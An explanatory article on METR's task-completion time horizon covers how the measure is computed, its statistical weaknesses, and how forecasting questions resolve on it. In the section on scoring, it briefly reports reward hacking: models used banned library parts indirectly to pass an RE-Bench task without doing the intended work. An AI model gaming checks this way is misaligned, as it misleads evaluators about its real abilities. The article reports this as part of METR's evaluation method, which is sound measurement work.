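# METR's task-completion time horizon as a target for AI coding forecasts

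## What is a time horizon, and why do forecasters use it?

The 50% time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model has a 50% time horizon of one hour, METR predicts that it will complete a task that takes a skilled person one hour about half the time. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 for mostly software tasks. Forecasters now use it to predict how soon AI systems will do long pieces of work without help, and to judge whose predictions were correct.

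Suppose a temp agency lists office jobs by the time a competent person needs for each: five minutes to rename a folder of files, an hour to reconcile a month's receipts, a day to build a budget spreadsheet from scratch. A new temp gets nearly all the five-minute jobs right, about half of the one-hour jobs and almost none of the day-long ones. This temp's 50% time horizon is one hour. It stays one hour whether the temp spends four minutes or all night on the receipts, because the hour is the time a competent person needs for the job.

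The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI runs. People often confuse the two. Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reported that AI had been "doubling the amount of time it can stay on task". METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that AI agents (models with software that lets them use tools and act over many steps) typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

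METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as something a new hire or freelance contractor, with little or no background on the project, could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

### METR and where the measure came from

METR stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. A 2026 Indian Express article describes it as about 30 people in a shared office. It split from another AI safety non-profit in 2023. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help testing their models. METR also does work beyond the time horizon. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which METR published in November 2026.

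*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. The paper used 170 tasks, the shortest of which took people seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, at 56 minutes, was to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program to do it. Among the longest was an eight-hour task to make a tool for testing trading strategies run many times faster. METR timed skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, as they did most of the tasks for pay, and then gave AI agents the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues used both sets of results to calculate each model's time horizon, which is the human completion time at which the model's predicted chance of success falls to 50%.

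On this first task suite, now called TH1.0, OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% time horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the original March 2025 chart, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Between those two models, the longest horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

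Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with the idea of rating machines by human time. In a 2023 essay, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo tried to make the notion of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) more exact by attaching a length of time to it. A "t-AGI" is a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who get time *t* to do the task. A one-month AGI would beat people given a month of working hours, about 167, and Ngo argued that it would necessarily surpass them at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on predicting human task times from model results, credits METR with putting this idea into practice.

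METR's time horizon differs a lot from Ngo's definition, which covers tasks in general and requires the machine to do better than people. METR uses a particular list of tasks, mostly software, and requires the AI to succeed half the time. It uses human performance only to measure how long the tasks take. An AI with a one-month horizon on METR's tasks would therefore not necessarily be a one-month AGI. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, though they suspect that such a system might be very capable in general.

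### Forecast questions, proxies and drift

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will carry out a month-long programming project alone, well enough that a company would use the result. Nobody publishes that as a number. Two honest observers could visit the same company and disagree about whether it had already happened. So the forecaster asks something narrower:

*Will METR publish a 50% time horizon of 167 hours or more for any AI model before 1 January 2028?*

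This invented example is a forecast question, which asks about the future and has a deadline and an answer that everyone can check. People assign probabilities to such questions and, in some places, bet on them. The resolution rules specify what evidence settles the question, and how. Here, the rules would have to name METR's web page as the evidence. They should also cover what happens if METR later corrects a figure, changes its task suite, or never tests the model that everyone has in mind.

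Each of these cases has happened before. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its method, which changed horizons it had already published. In January 2026, it moved from TH1.0 to a larger suite, TH1.1. It also warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. The estimates are also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 (TH1.1, as of 2 April 2026) was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. A rule based on the central estimate and one based on the lower end of the interval would give opposite answers for any threshold between 5 and 12 hours.

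In the invented question, METR's number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome the forecaster cares about. A proxy that differs from the outcome by a constant factor does little harm. If the horizon were always ten times the length of the projects companies could hand over to AI, a forecaster could divide by ten. The proxy becomes misleading when the factor changes over time, which is called drift. METR might publish a figure of 170 hours in 2027 while companies still gave month-long projects to people, because the goals change midway and much of the necessary knowledge is known only to a colleague. A forecaster who said yes would win the bet but be wrong about which projects companies could hand over to AI.

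Training could make a model's time horizon rise faster than its ability at other work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks then fell in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, skills that AI companies already train for. The essay does not accuse the companies of training for the sake of the chart, but concentrating on the skills METR measures would have the same effect whatever the reason.

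### Why forecasters moved to hours

Most older tests of AI are fixed sets of questions with a percentage score. Once models get nearly everything right, the score no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers write a harder test whose percentages can't be compared with the old ones. Kwa and colleagues complained that this left no meaningful way to compare GPT-2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Forecasting was even harder. Second Thoughts argued that nobody could predict the test scores of the AIs of 2027 because nobody had yet written tests hard enough to challenge them.

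Any task can be placed on a scale of how long it takes a person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a "common currency" between very different kinds of task. The scale also continues past the hardest task anyone has built, so a forecaster can ask when AI will reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) before a test that long exists. Kwa and colleagues extended the TH1.0 trend and got a central estimate of mid-2029 for a one-month horizon on software tasks, or 2027 and perhaps sooner if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 held.

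The trend was also more regular than METR had expected, according to its chief executive, Beth Barnes, in an article carried by The Indian Express. With steady exponential growth, even a large error in the measured horizons moves a forecast date relatively little. If every horizon on the chart were ten times too long, correcting them would delay the forecast date by about 23 months, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings at seven months each. This assumes that the error stays constant, so it doesn't hold if the error drifts.

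Time horizons are also easier for ordinary readers to understand than percentages on a coding test. Lee could describe the whole history in familiar units: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. (These are METR's figures as of 2 April 2026, on TH1.1 except for GPT-3.5, for which METR had only a TH1.0 value.)

The same proportional increase in time horizon can be easier or harder to achieve depending on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and estimated how hard tasks are for AIs depending on how long they take humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both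 are tenfold increases.

A time horizon in hours has no upper limit, but every task suite has a ceiling, above which it has too few hard tasks to measure a model. In May 2026 METR posted a notice on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its TH1.1 suite. Its next suite, TH2, came with a 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

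When METR changes its task suite, horizons are still measured in time, but the values for the same model can change. When METR (2026) released TH1.1 in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. These figures all predate the March correction. This is still better than having to start again with a new benchmark's percentage scores, but a forecaster who draws one line through figures from several suites is mixing slightly different quantities.

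### Its reach in 2026, and five doubts

By 2026 many people outside AI development and testing were following the chart. The article in The Indian Express describes Wall Street investors who study it for signs of a boom or a slowdown, AI companies that compete over their scores, and chief executives who have changed strategy because they believe AI may replace whole departments. Witkin's critique *Against the METR graph*, from January 2026, reports that the AI Futures Project had called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". That group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, so its view of the measure matters for some of the most widely read forecasts in the field. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of around 16 hours on TH1.1, and the alarm on social media led Marcus to write a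 rebuttal, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

There are five main reasons to doubt how reliable the time horizon is. The first concerns the human timings, because everything else depends on them. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that it rated at eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were few and unrepresentative.

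METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a horizon measured on these tasks is weak evidence about AI performance in law or nursing.

Marcus mainly objects to the 50% bar, since most employers would supervise a worker who fails half of their jobs. The 80% time horizon, which requires success on four tasks in five, was four to six times shorter than the 50% one on TH1.0 (March 2025).

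METR's tasks also have clear instructions, and a program can check most of the answers. Messier tasks may have unclear goals, require a lot of prior context, involve other people or lack an automatic check. METR found in its original paper that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its suite. The November 2026 update went further towards messy work by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

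Finally, it is uncertain whether the doublings carry over to work in practice. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists a better understanding of how test scores relate to real-world capabilities among the organisation's aims. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That is fast progress, but it is still below a 50% success rate, on tasks much shorter than the 12-hour time horizon that METR had given Claude Opus 4.6 on TH1.1. The models and the tasks differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, nevertheless argues from data like these that the gap between METR-based forecasts and real research work grows every month. Such a growing gap would be drift, but OpenAI's series covers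 only seven months at one company.

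## How does METR turn task results into one number?

METR turns roughly a thousand passes and failures into a single figure, such as 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (TH1.1, as of March 2026). Every step involves choices, and a few of these have changed published figures by hours. This section describes the steps in TH1.1, not the later TH2 that Kinniment and colleagues reported on.

### From tasks to passes and failures

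TH1.1 has 228 tasks. METR (2026), a March 2026 note on METR's modelling assumptions, counts 157 from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people from a minute to 30 hours. Another 66 are single steps that take seconds, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems that METR rates at eight hours each. Each task consists of written instructions, usually some starting files, and a program that scores the answer. METR also assigns each task a human time, either measured or estimated.

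METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose the agent software, which gives the model its tools, and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then gives the model six independent attempts at each task in the main set, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. The runs take about a day in theory, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails and some tasks need repairs.

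METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. Many tasks allow only those two results. For tasks scored between 0 and 1, METR sets a pass mark at the human level. On RE-Bench, for example, Kwa and colleagues used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. A near miss therefore counts the same as no progress.

METR also looks for reward hacks, where a model earns the score without doing the work. One RE-Bench task asks for a text-prediction model but bans certain parts of a software library. Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used the banned parts indirectly, in a way that no automatic check could catch. So METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and decide whether to change the result.

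TH1.1 groups similar tasks into about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 tasks. In one family, the tasks are to make crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can make one can probably make the others. To keep large families from dominating the result, METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR found that dropping the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

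### The success curve

METR fits a separate success curve to each model's results. It uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes with some quantity, in this case human time. The method works with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 75% success rate gives odds of 3, and a 50% rate gives odds of 1. METR assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line each time the human time doubles:

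log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · log2(human time in minutes)

The log2 term counts doublings from one minute, so it is 3 for an 8-minute task and 8 for a 256-minute task. The number *a* sets how well the model does on a one-minute task, and the slope *b* sets how much each doubling lowers its chance of success. The fitting program searches for the *a* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

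Suppose the fit gives *a* = 4.8 and *b* = 0.6. At the 50% horizon the odds are 1 and the log-odds are zero, so 0.6 × log2(minutes) must equal 4.8. Then log2(minutes) is 8, and the horizon is 2^8 = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. For a one-hour task, log2(60) is about 5.91, so the log-odds are 4.8 − 0.6 × 5.91, or about 1.26. That means odds of about 3.5 to 1, or a 78% chance of success. For a 16-hour task, the log-odds are about −1.14 and the chance of success is 24%.

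If the model still passes 78% of one-hour tasks but its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, with *b* = 0.5, then *a* has to drop to about 4.2. The horizon becomes about 342 minutes, a third longer than before.

| Human time of the task | Success with *b* = 0.6 | Success with *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 78% | 78% |
| 4 hours | 51% | 56% |
| 16 hours | 24% | 32% |
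| **50% horizon** | **256 minutes** | **342 minutes** |

The two curves are nearly identical on tasks of an hour or less. They differ on long tasks, of which METR has few. Much of a strong model's horizon therefore depends on the slope, which depends partly on short tasks that the model nearly always passes. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, so anything that changes the slope affects that figure too.

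A model tends to either pass or fail a given task consistently, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean it has a 50% chance on each four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1.0, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across TH1.1. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% predicted by a straight-line fit with independent attempts. A sixth attempt at the same task therefore adds much less information than an attempt at a new one.

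### The confidence interval

METR could easily have written different tasks. To estimate how much the choice of tasks affects the horizon, it uses a bootstrap, which treats the data in hand as a stand-in for all the data one might have collected. A program draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It refits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and used the range that holds the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

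The intervals around METR's estimates are wide. METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.0, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) said it couldn't tell whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. More long tasks help narrow the intervals. When METR moved to TH1.1 that month, it raised the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and Claude Opus 4.5's upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times (both before the March correction).

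Much of the error is common to all models. If the four-hour tasks in the suite happen to be easy, every model's horizon comes out too long. Comparisons between models and the trend over time are therefore more reliable than any single figure. Even so, METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. The answer to a forecast question about whether the next release will narrowly beat the current record depends largely on noise.

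### How modelling choices moved the figures

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in the fitting program. The program used regularisation to penalise steep slopes, and METR had set the penalty too strong, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve lengthens a strong model's horizon, as in the worked example, but tends to shorten a weak model's, because most of a weak model's results are on tasks beyond its horizon and the curve pivots around those.

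METR reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the longest at the time, fell from about 14.5 hours (according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*) to 11 hours 59 minutes. A forecast that its horizon was above 14 hours would have been right on 2 March and wrong on 4 March, though the model and its test results hadn't changed.

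The mistake led METR to check how much its other choices mattered, and it found that failures on very short tasks can affect the horizon in an odd way. A logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail such tasks. Real models sometimes do, and when one fails a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success, the fit flattens the whole curve. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this only improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled. Among the models METR checked, only Claude Opus 4.6 had a large fall in its 50% horizon, probably because that horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

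METR also tried 11 other ways of drawing the curve, some with fatter tails and some with no fixed shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, the longest 50% horizon was about one and a half times the shortest. To compare the methods, METR hid one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and measured how well it predicted the hidden results. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted them best. This suggests that the separate slopes METR estimates for each model mostly reflect noise, which matters because the slope can change a horizon by a third, as the worked example shows.

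The choice of tasks matters at least as much. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Without the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons change by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's drops by 40% because of a few RE-Bench tasks on which it did far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. It passed one of them every time, while Opus 4.5 had always failed it, and on another the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. A model may have seen public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR concluded that the high scores seemed legitimate and that a small number of tasks can change a horizon substantially.

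Errors in the human times also tend to inflate the longest ones, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. METR estimated the effect by adding extra random error to the times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, but METR warned against relying on the exact number. Adding as much error as the data probably already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

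| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6's results (TH1.1) | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published, February 2026 | about 14.5 hours |
| After the correction of 3 March 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| All failures under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

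Every value in the table lies inside the 5-to-66-hour interval around METR's April 2026 figure, so all are consistent with it. But most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried shortened recent models' 50% horizons, so considering only the fitting, a TH1.1 figure near the top of the range is more likely to be too long than too short.

### Claude Code and Codex as agent software

METR runs most models with its own general-purpose agent software. One version, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another, Triframe, has one copy of the model give advice, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals before any action is taken. Companies sell coding products tuned for their own models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If models performed much better in those products, METR's horizons would understate what customers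 can already buy.

In February 2026, METR (2026) used TH1.1 to compare its own agent software with Claude Code and Codex. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, about what two equally good programs would produce. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in METR's Triframe in only 14.5% of samples, which slightly favors Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

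Judging from the transcripts, the commercial products may have gained nothing because companies build them for use with a person who checks in, and METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. METR also tested whether the token limit had held Claude Code back. Raising it from 8 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) to 32 million barely changed the horizon in a preliminary measurement.

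The comparison covered only two models, and METR didn't test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex. METR doubted that this version would more than double the horizon, but the difference could still be sizeable. For the two models tested, the choice of agent software seems to matter less than the choice of tasks.

The platform that runs the agent software can also affect a model's measured horizon. When METR moved its evaluations to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute, it reran five models on the same TH1.0 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of the change is random variation between runs, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the old platform. METR's figures therefore reflect both the model and the software used to run it.

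### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, so it treats the step from 4 to 8 minutes as the same increase in difficulty as the step from 4 to 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's public results.

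Exam designers face a similar problem. They usually estimate how hard a question is from who gets it right, using a set of methods called item response theory. Kwa and colleagues had chosen to take difficulty directly from human time instead, partly so that one model's horizon wouldn't depend on how other models performed. Nguyen and Fithian combined the two approaches. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined segments that can bend wherever the data require. The spline may never slope downwards, so longer tasks can't come out easier, and all 26 AIs share it:

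log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · *f*(log2(human time in minutes))

Here *f* is the spline, which converts human time into difficulty for an AI. Each AI has its own *a*, and all AIs share the same *b*. Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller version in which each task has its own difficulty, which varies around the value the spline gives. In that version, tasks from one family tend to be hard or easy together, and repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way.

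To check whether the bends were real, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. They graded the predictions with proper scoring rules, which give the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probabilities. A common example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the result. Two of their four scores measured only where a method placed the horizon, at around 50% and 80% success. They combined the four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks, for 12 measures in total.

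Their benchmark was the single-slope logistic curve that had done best in METR's own test, and it beat METR's published method on 11 of the 12 measures. Both spline models then beat the benchmark on all 12. The advantage is small and uneven. For most individual AIs, the intervals are too wide to tell which model is better, and much of the gain comes from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

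Those AIs gain most because their horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises with task length. Elsewhere the spline is close to straight. In the flat range, a small gain in ability lets an AI complete many more tasks, so its horizon can jump from 4 minutes to 15. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's horizons for these AIs fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the straight line and the spline give nearly the same success curves.

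Nguyen and Fithian then ignored human time and plotted each AI's ability, the number *a* in their fuller version, rescaled to fit METR's chart. The result almost matched METR's published horizons (R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match) and fit them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. In effect, METR's chart shows a general ability score labeled in minutes and hours. The labels are roughly right for most of the range but misleading between 2 and 30 minutes.

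This has mixed consequences for a forecast question that counts doublings, such as "How many times will the longest horizon double in 2027?" As a measure of ability, METR's doublings are close to equal, because each one multiplies the odds of success on any given task by about the same factor. In the worked example, doubling the horizon from 256 to 512 minutes raises *a* from 4.8 to 5.4, which raises the success rate from 78% to 86% on one-hour tasks and from 24% to 37% on 16-hour tasks.

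Each doubling of the horizon doesn't represent the same increase in the length of job an AI can take on. Forecasters who fit a trend through the GPT-4 era are using horizons whose values in minutes are unreliable. The same problem could recur with the longest tasks. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should continue the straight line. Beyond a day, difficulty might level off again, so that horizons would rise quickly with little gain in ability, or it might climb more steeply. Tests of the straight-line formula wouldn't reveal either.

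A question writer who cares about jobs of a certain length can avoid the conversion by asking when AI's chance of success on tasks of that length will reach 80%. The answer doesn't depend on whether one doubling equals another, but it still depends on METR's figures for how long tasks take humans, and on having enough tasks of that length to measure the success rate. Nguyen and Fithian also plot each AI's chance of success on tasks that take humans a fixed time, such as four hours, against its release date.

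## Which forecasts are settled by the time horizon, and under what rules?

At least eight public forecast questions since 2025 have depended on METR's horizons. Most are on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that users write. An answer's price, shown as a percentage, is roughly the traders' joint estimate of its probability. The person who writes a question usually also decides its outcome, so the wording of the resolution rules matters a lot.

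### The questions and their rules

Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has the loosest rules. Traders bet on whether METR's longest 50% horizon will pass each of 18 thresholds, from 6 to 50 hours, by the end of the year. The question's writer may settle a threshold as yes as soon as a model passes it. The rules don't cover a change of task suite or a year in which METR publishes nothing. They also don't specify whether the deadline applies to the model or to METR's measurement, though the measurement is the more natural reading.

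Two other questions, both on Manifold, concern the best horizon of any model released by a certain date and allow METR two more months to test it. *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* covers models released by the end of February and uses METR's figures as of 30 April. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* covers models released by 31 August and closes on 31 October. Its writer expected METR to add harder tasks and chose to follow whatever METR published as its headline result.

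Some questions are about how fast the horizon grows instead of the record. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies a question from a yearly forecasting survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Manifold's *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* would settle as yes if the state of the art (SotA), meaning the longest horizon so far, reached 80 minutes within 212 days of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025. That threshold was twice the value of METR's trend line on the release date.

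Metaculus, another forecasting site, has a question about the 80% horizon in the 2026 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* lets people bet on the Metaculus outcome.

| Question | Reliability | Suite allowed | Date that counts | If METR publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best horizon by February 2026 (Manifold) | 50% | METR's most comprehensive set of tasks | Model's release by 28 February; METR's figure as of 30 April | Possibly void if METR reports only on separate groups of tasks |
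| Best horizon by August 2026 (Manifold) | 50% | Whatever METR uses for its headline result | Model's release by 31 August; two more months for METR's figure | Possibly void if there is no headline result and new tests are hard to compare |
| Best horizon in 2026 (Manifold) | 50% | No limit | METR's measurement by 31 December, on the natural reading | No rule; the existing record would presumably stand |
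| Doubling time in 2026 (AI Digest survey and Manifold) | Not stated; traders assume 50% | A clear successor of comparable difficulty | Model's release in 2026; the judge may include later evaluations | The fit uses earlier record-setting models |
| Doubling in under seven months (Manifold) | 50% | METR's, or another organisation's with an equivalent method | Model's public release by 24 September 2025; 30 more days for the figure | Another organisation's figure may settle it |
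| Three-hour horizon (Metaculus and Manifold) | 80% | No limit in the summary | METR's estimate during 2026 | No rule in the summary |

The AI Digest survey has the most detailed rules. Its judge, Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, first picks out the record-setting models, meaning those with the longest horizon of any model when they came out. At each new record, he takes all the record-setters from the previous 12 months, plots the natural logarithm of their horizons against their release dates in days, and fits a straight line. Then:

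doubling time = ln 2 / slope of the line

Suppose the record rises from 5 hours to 20 hours over 330 days. If the records in between lie on a steady exponential, the slope is ln 4 / 330, or 0.0042 per day, and the doubling time is 165 days, about 5.4 months. If the only record in between is 6 hours on day 240, the fitted line is flatter and the doubling time is about 6.5 months. The two doubling times fall under different answers on the survey's list, even though the starting and ending horizons are the same.

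Fitting a line reduces the influence of a single lucky score and lets the question resolve even if METR stops publishing. One trader calculated that if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, the fit would have used the seven record-setters in the year before that model's release and given a doubling time of 3.7 months. A bet on "3.5 to 4 months" would then have won based on models that mostly came out in 2025.

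The survey also counts an AI's result only if its computing costs no more than the wages of a person doing the same task to the same standard. METR's published method makes no such comparison, so in principle Lifland could reject a horizon that METR considers valid.

Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* asks whether the doubling time will exceed six months for at least a four-month period before 2026, but doesn't specify how to calculate it. On TH1.0, going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes) to GPT-5 (137 minutes) in about 163 days gives a doubling time of 4.4 months. Starting from o3 (92 minutes), released in April 2025, gives 6.4 months, so two traders could reach opposite answers by choosing different starting models.

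### What METR promises to publish

METR hasn't agreed to supply answers to any of these questions. METR says it publishes a horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. It sets no deadline, tends to prioritize evaluations that people use to assess the risks of AI acting autonomously, and sometimes skips notable models.

A delay between a model's release and METR's publication of its horizon can change a forecast question's answer. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR added it to its page on 4 February 2026. If a question had asked for the longest horizon of 2025, the answer would be Claude Opus 4.5 (4 hours 49 minutes on TH1.0) going by METR's publication date, but GPT-5.2 (about 6 hours on TH1.1, as of April 2026) going by the model's release date. The 30-day allowance in the question about doubling in seven months would have been too short to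 include GPT-5.2.

Changes to the task suite cause a different problem. The AI Digest survey closed on 25 January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, four days before METR released TH1.1 with new estimates for 14 models. Forecasters had used TH1.0 figures, but the rules allow a successor suite to settle the question. One trader noted that TH1.1 raised the horizons of late-2025 models, which would make growth during 2026 look slower.

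The suite changed again on 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues reported results on TH2. The survey's successor clause requires a new suite's tasks to be about as difficult as earlier tasks that take people the same time. TH2's more open-ended tasks may be harder for an AI than automatically checked ones that take people just as long. Lifland must therefore decide whether TH2 qualifies, and that decision could change the doubling time.

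METR's own staff thought there was a large risk that a question about the end of 2026 would have no clear answer. A staff member asked colleagues what the longest 50% horizon would be by then, assuming METR still reported something like its current measure. On average, the 12 people who answered for 16 hours gave a 68% chance of passing it, and the 10 who answered for 32 hours gave 29%. The average probability that the question would resolve as ambiguous was about 40%. The staff member explained that METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours and that its attempts to extend the suite might fail. Traders copied the results into the comments on Manifold.

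The poll was small and informal, and about half of the respondents were technical researchers, but it shows how much the chance of a void outcome matters. Taking the averages at face value, the chance of a clear yes on 32 hours was 0.6 × 0.29, or about 17%. The chance of a clear no was about 43%, and of a void 40%. If a site returns everyone's stakes when a question is void, traders should ignore the 40% and price a yes at 29%. If the question's writer treats a missing figure as a no, traders should price a yes at 17%. Early in 2026, the price on Manifold was 23%.

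METR (2026) called TH1.1 "nearly saturated" in its February progress report, but Newsroom America reported an updated time horizon plot in November. That rules out the simplest reason to void a forecast, which is that METR published nothing. A judge could still void one by deciding that the new figures are too different from the old ones.

### One question under two sets of rules

The question "Will METR's longest 50% horizon be above 32 hours by 31 December 2026?" could be settled under either of these two sets of rules, which are loosely based on the Manifold questions above.

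**Rules A.** The question settles as Yes if METR publishes a 50% horizon above 32 hours for any AI system by 31 December 2026. It may settle early.

Under **Rules B**, the forecast resolves yes if METR's headline 50% horizon is above 32 hours on 28 February 2027 for any model released by 31 December 2026. The forecast is void if METR's new tests are too different to compare with its mid-2025 estimates.

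Suppose a company releases a model on 1 December. On 18 December, METR publishes a horizon of 36 hours for it on TH2. On 20 January, METR finds an error in its calculation and lowers the figure to 30 hours. This 17% cut is within the range of the corrections METR made in March 2026.

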